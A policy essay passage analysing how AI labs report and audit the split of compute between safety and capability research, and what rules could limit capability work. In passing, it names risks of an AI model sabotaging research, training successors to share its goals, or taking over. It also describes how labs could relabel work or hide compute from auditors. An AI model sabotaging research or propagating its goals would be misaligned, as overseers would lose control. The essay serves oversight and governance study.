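In Anthropic's 6% estimate, research that improves both safety and capability doesn't count as safety. It stays in the R&D total, so it lowers safety's share just as pure capability research does.

Unlike Anthropic, which defines safety research, Dean and Larsen define capability research. They count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also makes models safer. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the lab to help with any of these.

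Under both rules, therefore, mixed work isn't safety research. The rules differ on work that improves neither capability nor safety, which Dean and Larsen put in the same row as safety research. They may also differ on how much a project must benefit capabilities to count as mixed. Dean and Larsen aren't consistent about this. Their main definition refers to "any" positive effect, but their category for other research allows "minimal" effects and their description of internal safety use allows effects that aren't "significant". A strict reading of "any" would leave very little in the category, because almost everything a lab learns about its models could help someone improve them.

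Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give. They argue that the exact boundary isn't very important as long as a lab can't use compute from outside the capability category to make large capability gains. This test is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI progress, but it is much less helpful for finding out how much a lab invests in safety, since the answer may depend almost entirely on where the boundary lies.

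Westover and Sheffield also want a definition that a law or voluntary commitment could use to slow AI progress. Under the definition they want, a large cut in the compute it covers would slow progress substantially, even if labs changed or reframed their work to get around it. Experts would also largely agree on how to classify a given job, even if they disagreed about how much the job really helps.

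They point out that counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet all these conditions. They prefer a narrower definition because labs could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other uses, but suggest dropping either exemption if it proves too hard to judge.

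When it is unclear whether work counts as capability research, Westover and Sheffield lean towards counting it, but they care little about how the definition treats jobs that use very little compute. This would avoid much argument, since a lab could have an AI classifier label thousands of small jobs and have people study the few hundred that use most of the chips.

### Four jobs under the three rules

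An interpretability study examines what happens inside a model, for example whether the model recognises that someone is testing it. Under Anthropic's rule, the study counts as safety research unless it also improves capabilities. If the researchers discover that a certain kind of training data makes the model worse at arithmetic, the lab could use that finding to build a better model, so a strict reading of Dean and Larsen's rule would make the study capability research. Under their looser wording, it stays in other research if the benefit is minimal. The study looks like a good candidate for Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow safety work, provided the lab can show that it is narrow.

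The classification may also depend on when someone makes it, because nobody can know at the start of an interpretability study what it will find. A lab might call the study safety research in March, based on its purpose, and capability research in June, based on its results.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Running the test doesn't improve the model, so it belongs in Dean and Larsen's "other research" category. Westover and Sheffield would probably count it as narrow safety work, though many such tests are too small to affect the totals. It would count as safety under Anthropic's rule, assuming the company treats testing as research.

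But the materials for a dangerous-capability test can also be useful for training. A good hacking test needs realistic networks and an automatic way to score each attempt, and so does reinforcement learning. One research entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log has a script called "evals.py", which sounds like testing, and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2", which sounds like reinforcement learning. To classify the job, someone would have to look beyond the names and check whether the model learned from its attempts, or whether the lab used the results to train another model.

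Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest case of mixed work, since it makes the model both safer and more useful. Anthropic's rule therefore excludes it from safety, and Dean and Larsen's rule counts it as capability research. Westover and Sheffield's preference for caution suggests the same classification, but a lab might claim the exemption for narrow product development. That claim would be reasonable for a small job that teaches a model one bank's report format, but much weaker for a large run that improves how the model handles every kind of instruction.

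The last job is a set of customer conversations that the lab later uses for training. Anthropic's calculation counts only the training, because serving a customer isn't R&D. Dean and Larsen would also add the original inference to the capability total, even if the lab paraphrases the conversations before using them. Otherwise a lab could produce training data by offering a free service and report all the compute for that service as serving customers. Westover and Sheffield generally want to protect customers' access to models, but their requirement that labs shouldn't be able to reframe capability work suggests they would count at least some of this compute as capability work.

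Counting the compute behind customer conversations that are later used for training would be awkward. A lab might serve a customer in June and decide to train on the conversation only in September, after publishing its June figures. It would have to either correct the June report or estimate in advance how much it would use. A lab might also search 100 conversations to find one worth training on, and a report that counted only that one would omit most of the compute that went into finding it.

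| Job | Anthropic | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | Safety, unless it also improves capabilities | Other research if the benefit to capabilities is minimal, but capability research on a strict reading | Probably exempt as narrow safety work |
| Dangerous-capability test | Safety, if testing counts as research | Other research, unless the results help to train a model | Probably exempt, and often too small to matter |
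| Training a model to follow instructions | Mixed, so not safety | Capability research | Probably capability work, unless it is narrow product development |
| Customer conversations later used for training | Outside the calculation until the training begins | Added to the capability total | Probably capability work, at least in part |

The same lab could report very different shares of safety research depending on the rule it used. Suppose a lab has 60,000 chips doing research. It uses 2,400 for interpretability studies, 600 for dangerous-capability tests, 6,000 to train models to follow instructions, and the other 51,000 for pure capability research. Under Anthropic's rule, 3,000 chips, or 5%, would count as safety research. On the strictest reading of Dean and Larsen's rule, only the tests would fall outside the capability category, so the safety share would be 1%. If the lab counted all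 mixed work as safety, including the instruction training, it could report 15%.

### How a lab could relabel its work

A lab that wanted to look safer would have a strong reason to move jobs out of capability research, and a small move would be enough. In Dean and Larsen's example, relabelling 4 percentage points of capability research as other research would double other research from 4% to 8%, while capability research would fall only from 64% to 60%. Small classification errors therefore distort a published safety share much more than a published capability share.

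Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. Dean and Larsen expect labs to classify jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Suppose the classifiers are right 97% of the time for both capability research and other research. They would wrongly move about 1.9 percentage points from capability research to other research, and only about 0.1 points the other way. The lab would report 5.8% for other research when the true figure was 4%. A single overall error rate would hide this, so the report should give a separate rate for each category.

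In the simplest case of deliberate relabelling, a lab could call its instruction training "alignment training" and move it to the safety team. Anthropic's rule prevents this only if the lab admits that the work is mixed, and so far Anthropic makes that judgement about its own work. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a new name or owner would not change the classification, because it depends on what the job does and the log contains the job's code and data. Westover and Sheffield designed their definition to withstand this sort of reframing, but their exemptions would give labs a strong incentive to describe broad work as narrow.

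A lab could also split a mixed project and report the parts separately. Suppose it uses 1,000 chips to generate examples of good behaviour and 5,000 to train a model on them. It might report the 1,000 as safety research and the 5,000 as capability research, although neither part is much use without the other. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, both parts count as capability research, because generating data for a more capable model is one of their main examples of it. The links in the log would help show that the two jobs belonged together.

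Safety projects that later turn out to be useful for something else are harder to deal with. A safety team might train a full-size model to study deception, and a product team might then release a version of it. Every label could have been accurate when the lab first reported it. Anthropic's exclusion of mixed work wouldn't catch this unless the company revised its earlier figures. Under Dean and Larsen's rule the work should count as capability research, but the fortnightly report would come out before anyone knew about the product use. One remedy would be to reclassify the whole project if a capability or product team later used its models, data or code.

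Monitoring also gives labs an opportunity to count training compute as safety work. A model that scores answers for harmfulness is a safeguard when it checks what customers receive, but it also contributes to training if the lab uses its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen's log would link each monitor to the work it checks, so a monitor linked mostly to training jobs would stand out.

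Finally, a lab could do research with compute that isn't counted in its research total. Lifland points out that it might use another company's models for its AI research, or do the research with its own public models and then use the results internally. If its engineers used a rival's coding agent, for example, the rival would report that compute as serving customers. None of the three rules can fix this by defining research more carefully, because the lab's research total doesn't include the compute.

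Dean and Larsen consider outside compute and misclassified capability research the most worrying problems, since both can distort the figures without anyone setting out to deceive. A manager under pressure to show a better share might choose the more favourable label for each doubtful project. Dean and Larsen recommend that every report state that the company isn't doing either. Managers might be more careful if they had to sign a specific statement that could prove false, though this wouldn't stop a determined liar.

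### The cost of a strict rule

A strict rule is harder to cheat, but it can discourage useful safety work. If training a model to be more honest counts as capability research, a lab under pressure to reduce its capability share can do so by cutting honesty training, which might make its next model less safe. Westover and Sheffield's exemption for narrow safety work only partly solves this problem, because much of the training that makes a released model safe also makes it useful.

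A strict rule can also make a lab seem less interested in safety than it is. Two labs might each put 1% of their research compute into dangerous-capability tests, while one uses ten times as much compute as the other to make its models reliable. If reliability work counts as capability research, their reports will look the same.

Labs could avoid much of the dispute by reporting mixed work separately. If the lab with 60,000 research chips counted the interpretability studies as safety, its report would show 5% for safety, 10% for mixed work and 85% for capability research. A reader measuring safety effort could put it between 5% and 15%. A regulator who wanted to slow progress could add the mixed work to capability research, for a total of 95%.

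Labs would also gain less from relabelling their work. Moving capability research into the mixed row wouldn't raise the safety figure that counts only pure safety work, or lower the capability figure that includes mixed work. A lab could still gain by moving mixed work into the pure safety row, but it would have to claim that the work had little or no benefit for capabilities, which is much harder to defend than claiming that the work has something to do with safety.

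### One number for each model

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) proposes that labs publish how much compute they used to train each model, which requires none of this classification. Labs already have to know the number for their reports to regulators, so she thinks they could release it within a day. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for the research site Our World in Data, that AI companies should have to publish it.

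Ritchie wants the figures because they would help show why AI is improving. If the main cause is more training compute, progress is largely limited by how fast companies can build chip factories, data centres and power supplies. If the main cause is better ways to design and train models, far fewer physical limits apply and progress could be much faster.

Outsiders can't easily separate the two causes at present. Nearly all the figures in Our World in Data's chart of training compute are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. An estimate of 10^26 operations could therefore describe a model that took 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or 3 × 10^27, far above California's. Half the models, mostly frontier ones, are missing from the chart because researchers couldn't make even a rough estimate. No company has directly reported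 the compute for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline, and almost all of those from the past year have no estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the pretraining loss of their models over time. Loss measures how well a model compresses text, as Kaplan explains. It doesn't measure how much compute the training took, so a fall in loss could come from more compute or from better know-how.

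One of Ritchie's readers objected that companies would count operations differently, and that an operation on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on Nvidia's newest systems. Inconsistent counting is a real problem. The EU, for example, includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which could make up much of the total for some models. A common counting rule could fix this fairly easily, and would be much simpler to write than a definition of safety research. The difference between chips matters less, because the figure counts training operations, not the hours the chips ran. Labs would still need to state the numerical precision, since an 8-bit operation is less exact than a 16-bit one.

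Ritchie's figures would leave out most of what a lab does with its chips. They wouldn't show how much compute went to customers, to safety research or to the experiments before a training run. Even within R&D, final training runs took only a minority of compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. If a lab doubled its experiments but trained its next model with the same number of operations as the last, its reported figures wouldn't change.

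Without the experiments, it is also harder to separate compute from know-how, as Ritchie does, because labs use compute to find better methods. If a lab's training compute stayed flat in her figures while its models improved quickly, know-how would be the likely cause. But the lab might have gained that know-how by using more compute for research, which only a breakdown like Dean and Larsen's would show.

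Ritchie describes her proposal as a starting point, and labs could adopt it before anyone settles the definition of safety research. It would also make a fuller report easier to check. If a lab reported how much compute each training run had used, and its fortnightly breakdown showed too little compute to account for those runs, an outsider would know that at least one figure was wrong.

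## Could an outsider check the report?

An auditor could check much of a lab's compute report against records that the lab and its suppliers already keep, but apparently none has yet done so at a frontier lab. Lifland divides the job into two tasks: confirming that the lab used its visible compute as claimed, and confirming that it has no hidden compute. An auditor who did only the first could confirm every label in a log of 100,000 chips without learning that the lab had 130,000.

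### How did the lab use its chips?

The auditor would begin with the job log. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks, so the logged jobs and idle time should add up to that. Other records can confirm parts of the log. Chips that the lab reports as idle should draw little power. The compute it reports for customers should be consistent with the number of tokens they bought or used for free. Cloud bills show which rented machines were running and when.

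These records don't show what a research job was for. To find out, the auditor would pick jobs at random, weighted by compute, read their code and data, and talk to the people who ran them. An auditor who checks 49 jobs and finds every label correct can be 95% confident that less than 6% of the compute is mislabeled. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 jobs, however big the lab is.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong label. Capability research is not sharply defined, as Westover and Sheffield acknowledge, so an auditor could disagree with an honest lab about how to label some work. Two auditors could classify the same sample separately and publish how often they disagreed, which would show readers how much of the uncertainty came from the definition.

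Customers' data is harder to check. The auditor can't read the text of customers who have zero data retention, and privacy rules may also block access to other customers' text. Suppose customers use 20% of a lab's compute, and a quarter of that falls under such restrictions. The auditor would then have to check 5% of the lab's compute using only account names, payments and token counts. Those records are enough to confirm that a customer exists and paid for about the right amount of work, but not to learn what the work was.

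### Does the lab have any other chips?

Buying or renting chips on this scale creates paperwork, including purchase orders, leases, delivery records and cloud bills. An auditor could ask the suppliers for their own copies, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances. Few companies can supply chips by the hundred thousand, so the auditor would not have many to ask.

Contracts alone don't show how many chips a lab has. Downing puts the TPU and GPU contracts in Anthropic's share filing at $800 billion, while Forlini puts the company's commitments at no more than $567 billion. The two totals evidently count different things, and both include capacity that will arrive over many years. An auditor would need the delivery dates to work out how much capacity the lab could use in a given fortnight.

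An auditor could use electricity records to check the report without relying on the lab's paperwork. OpenAI had a little over a kilowatt of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on its own capacity figure and Epoch AI's estimate of its chips. At that rate, 50,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would need about 55 megawatts, and the utility supplying them would have a record of it. But a power bill doesn't show who is renting the chips, so the auditor would still need the data centre's list of tenants.

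Outsiders can use estimates to detect only very large gaps between the compute a developer reports and the compute it uses. Epoch AI estimates the compute each developer uses rather than the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. That is the right quantity for an audit, but the estimates are rough. If OpenAI had reported a fifth less than Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025, its figure would still have been inside the 90% interval.

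The hardest compute to count is what a lab uses on other companies' chips. A lab's accounts should show what it paid for a rival's coding agent, but the lab's auditor has no right to see what the rival's chips did. Auditing several labs by the same method would help, because auditors could then compare what one lab said it bought with what another said it sold.

### From training runs to whole labs

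Some of these ideas come from earlier proposals for regulating large training runs. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested having AI chips occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. The developer would keep enough records for an inspector to confirm that the reported training had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

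The next year, Girish Sastry and colleagues explained why governments might regulate compute rather than data or algorithms. Compute is easier to detect and measure, governments can keep people from getting it, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Also in 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues concluded that cloud companies could tell whether a customer's job was large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it had used, without reading confidential data. The companies already had most of the information they would need.

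A developer might still try to avoid such a rule by splitting or modifying its work. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist proposed a way for cloud providers to detect this, based on what they thought providers could realistically observe. The problem matters less for a compute report, which counts every job regardless of size.

By 2026, the proposals covered all of a lab's research. Distinguishing training from inference had also become less useful, because so much research was inference. An auditor who knew only that a job was inference couldn't tell whether it served a customer or helped improve the next model.

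Researchers have also begun to test physical measurements on real hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, training a model or running one (inference). The sensor was a Rogowski coil, which fits around a power cable and needs no access to the chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical detector only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised them in one of five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

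Such a monitor would need fewer false alarms to be practical in a large data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and an auditor could ignore alarms that came from only a few chips. The method also needs an accurate recording of permitted work, which the auditor would have to supervise.

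An auditor checking a compute report would find electric current sensors most useful for confirming that chips reported as serving customers weren't training a model. The auditor would still have to read the code to tell safety research from capability research, because training a deliberately flawed model for a safety study may draw the same sort of current as training a better model.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy. David claims no expertise and used AI agents heavily for the research. The post addresses a harder problem than checking a lab's report, which is verifying a treaty between countries that each have a reason to cheat. If such a treaty paused training today, David expects that countries would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites,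 and that better tools would let them turn the data centres back on. An auditor invited by a lab can start with the lab's own records.

### How accurate could an audit be?

Dean and Larsen think their basic method of logging, classifying and checking jobs is too weak to verify a slowdown, because labs would then be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

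The 6% is a forecast about a system that no lab has adopted, so it can't be based on real audits. It is best treated as a target for auditors to test.

To get the error down to 6%, the auditor would have to do every part of the work well. If a lab used a tenth of its compute for research the auditor didn't know about, the error would stay above 6% however carefully the auditor classified the rest.

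Pressure to cheat also changes how errors add up. Suppose hidden chips, misclassified jobs and unreadable customer data could each throw the capability figure off by 3 percentage points. If the errors were accidental and independent, some would cancel out and the total would typically be about 5 points, but if a lab pushed them all in the same direction, the total would be 9. An error rate that auditors measured at a cooperative lab would therefore understate the error at a lab under pressure.

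How much a 6% error matters depends on whether it is 6% of the lab's total compute or 6% of the reported figure. The table shows both cases, using figures from Dean and Larsen's illustrations.

| Reported share of all compute | If the error is 6 percentage points | If the error is 6% of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research now, 66% | 60% to 72% | 62% to 70% |
| Capability research during a slowdown, 20% | 14% to 26% | 18.8% to 21.2% |
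| Other research, including safety, 4% | 0% to 10% | 3.8% to 4.2% |

Under either reading, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%. If the error is in percentage points, a lab that reported 20% might really be using 26%. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would then improve about 13% faster than it would at 20%, which would weaken a slowdown but not cancel it. Confirming safety's share would require a much smaller error, because with the same error a lab that reported 4% might be doing no safety research at all.

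A slowdown would also change where auditors should look. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of compute that serves customers grows from 19% to 51% as capability research shrinks. An error of 6 percentage points would then be less than an eighth of the compute that serves customers, which is the category where auditors can read the least.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of what outsiders can learn inside a lab. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR's own list of what Anthropic shared, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes training compute in each domain and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

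That was more than METR had expected. But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the evaluators lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and the company could decline individual requests. They worked from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. A compute audit on these terms would check a lab's records of its computing use without observing that use directly.

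Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute split, which might have given outsiders independent evidence about the company's 6% figure for safety research. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have continued the check anyway.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers got METR's main conclusions and a warning that most of the best evidence was missing. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but still thought the report worth having. He also wants Congress to obtain the full version.

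Redactions could do less damage to a compute report, because its main result is a short list of percentages that readers can use without knowing the project names. Readers would also need the auditor's error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, so a contract that let the lab redact those would defeat the purpose of the audit.

METR's access did expose weaknesses in Anthropic's public statements. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In a private version that METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A compute report could mislead in the same way without containing a false number, and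 only someone with the underlying records would notice.

A few months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report mistakenly counted a missing answer to a staff survey question as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, although it agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

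METR worked under quite different terms at Anthropic within a few months. When METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Brinsa writes that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions for the November study. Readers had to find the note on independence to know which terms applied.

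### Evaluators with an employee's access

Anthropic has since moved towards a permanent arrangement. In October it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share their conclusions with the public. Anthropic has also said that it wants embedded evaluators to monitor its figures on compute allocation, which would be close to the role Lifland has in mind for auditors.

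Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto the publication of their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A compute audit could be repeated fairly easily if another team could draw a new sample from the same log.

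Six evaluators may not be enough to check a compute report every two weeks. Even if they did nothing else, they would have only 12 person-weeks for each report, while METR's November study took about 27 to answer one question. Anthropic also wants evaluators to assess its models and safety practices.

Gyges (2026) objects to the whole idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw over conflicts of interest.

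Gyges was writing in September, before METR published the November study. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence in public and told readers when information was missing, so its social ties haven't kept it quiet. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access and has already dropped one of METR's checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

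### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, the consulting company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

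*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial relationship to protect and may rely on Claude for some of its own work. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do its work.

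Financial auditing partly solves this problem. A listed American company pays its own auditor, but a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, and a public body inspects the audit firms. Labs could copy this for compute reports fairly quickly. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the auditor. A regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every lab and assigning the auditors itself, so that no auditor would depend on the company it was checking for work.

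Legislation may settle some of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a lab that does its own hiring before the White House's December 31 deadline can still pick a firm it expects to be lenient.

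Auditing costs a frontier lab little. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, or about two days of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. A shared fund of that size could pay for much larger teams than the six people METR has at Anthropic. To be independent, the auditors would also need fixed terms, a right to the records and protection from dismissal by the lab.

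## Should rules set a minimum for safety or a limit on capability research?

A lab could meet a minimum share for safety research by diverting computing power from its customers, and keep improving its models as fast as before. A limit on capability research would slow that improvement, but the lab could sell all the freed computing power and do no extra safety research. Several proposals from 2026 therefore combine the two rules, or apply them only once the risk is high enough. With verified allocation figures, a regulator could enforce any of these rules, and rival labs could check that each was keeping an agreement. The effect of the rules on risk is far less certain, because every estimate depends on guesses about how dangerous fast progress is and how well safety research works.

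The table applies some of the proposed rules to a lab that starts with Gan's split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The last column uses his assumption that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Initial pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
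| A third of R&D goes to safety | 37% | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Safety minimum of 25%, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Safety minimum of 25%, taken from capability research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 77% |
| Capability limit of 15%, with freed chips going to customers | 15% | 5% | 80% | 55% |
| Minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5% | 25% | 70% | 32% |

A 25% minimum for safety either leaves the pace of capability research unchanged or cuts it by about a quarter, depending on where the lab takes the chips from. A rule that sets only the safety share leaves that choice to the lab.

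### Minimum shares for safety

In 2024, as Gan notes, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for safety and ethical use to receive no less than a third of AI R&D budgets. That is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because "ethical use" covers more than safety research and a budget includes salaries, so a lab could meet the call partly by hiring people.

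*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes tying the minimum to what models can do. Labs would commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

Both of ptd's numbers come from a comparison with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, so ptd uses the midpoint, 25%. For the score, ptd compares the $700 billion of damage from the worst nuclear disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack of the Binance cryptocurrency exchange, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The disaster was 117 to 233 times as costly, or seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, AI would reach that level of danger at a score of roughly 203 to 208.

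ptd admits that the danger assumption is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison also says little about how much safety research AI needs, since plant builders mostly pay for known protections such as containment buildings, while AI researchers are still looking for theirs. And 25% would arrive late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything at a score of about 210, one doubling of danger later by ptd's own rule. ptd calls the proposal "obviously, not enough" and defends it as something labs might accept, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

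The AI Futures Project had proposed its own 25% minimum for safety that summer, alongside a 70% minimum for serving customers. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes a way to stop labs from filling the safety quota with capability research. Labs would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety chips, and nearly all of the code. A lab that did capability research there would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would check that the lab had published the work, which is easier than judging whether it was safety research.

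A lab that had to publish all its safety research might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, and research on outdated models may not apply to the ones people use. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. As a fallback, it would let labs keep safety research private while auditors estimate how much each lab could gain from using the results in its main models.

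Neither version stops a lab from wasting the chips. A lab that wanted only to meet the quota could run the same test on its models thousands of times and publish results that taught other labs nothing. A sudden jump from 5% to 25% makes this a real danger, because a lab with 100,000 chips would have to find useful safety work for another 20,000 with no more safety researchers than before. The AI Futures Project would start the minimum at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if labs used it all for capabilities research, and raise it only if the safety work seemed useful. It would also let labs donate the compute to outside safety organisations, which would help if there are good experiments that a lab has no interest in running.

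### Limits on capability research

Dean and Larsen want to limit capability research directly. In their example, it falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while other research and safeguard classifiers each rise from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed chips go to serving customers, who would get more computing power at first but wait longer for better models.

Customers might not want that much more computing power. Idle chips earn nothing, so a lab would have a strong incentive to disguise research as customer service. For example, it could pay an outside company to generate training data with the lab's models, then report the work as external inference. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' exchanges with their models. Those promises would close this gap in the rule, but labs would lose a useful source of training data.

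Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI is so good at AI research that each advance speeds up the next. Any estimate of the delay depends on when the explosion would otherwise happen, how much research slows with less compute, and whether every leading lab obeys the limit.

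Gan's equations can help test whether a year's delay is plausible. Suppose a lab cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 15%, while its total compute keeps doubling every six months. Research slows to 48% of its old pace, then speeds up as total compute grows. If the explosion was six months away at full speed, the limit would delay it by about five months. The delay would be about nine months if the explosion was eighteen months away, and about twelve if it was three years away. The delay could never exceed thirteen months, because a lab under the limit always has as much research compute as an unrestricted lab had thirteen months earlier.

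A year is therefore a reasonable estimate if the explosion is still a few years off, but too long if it is close. The nine-month figure also depends on the other assumptions. It falls to about seven months if research responds less to compute (an exponent of 0.3 instead of Gan's 0.5), and rises to twenty if labs' compute stops growing.

Because the fleet keeps growing, a fixed percentage limit would cut research compute only once, after which it would grow at its old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human would need. The model ties growth in time horizon to growth in compute, and its assumptions rule out an explosion driven by software alone. If the model is right, a one-off cut would delay progress but not permanently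 slow it. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

Fixed shares also slow progress at the wrong time, according to the AI Futures Project. Most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models could help with safety research. As one alternative, it suggests letting labs use only models at least nine months old to do AI research. Compared with minimum shares, that rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later. It would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

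Dean and Larsen say a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as an international regime.

### Progress that piles up

A government could try to slow AI more simply by making labs wait for permission before each large training run. Lifland argues that this would leave a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that labs had found but not yet used. Suppose a regulator delays a lab's next large run for a year, and during that year the lab's experiments make training four times as efficient. When the run starts, the lab would get the whole gain in one model, and its safety team would have to deal with one large jump instead of several smaller ones.

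Lifland adds that China could steal the stored methods, and a Chinese lab would not have to wait before using them. For both reasons, he wants to slow software progress as well as training runs. An auditor could confirm that slowdown only with verified figures on how labs use their compute.

A limit on research creates an overhang of its own, because the lab keeps its chips. If a regulator lifted a 15% limit after a year, a lab could return to 66% and have more than four times as much research compute almost overnight. Its fleet might also have grown fourfold in the meantime. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the top speed of the later takeoff, partly because labs could run more AI researchers from the start.

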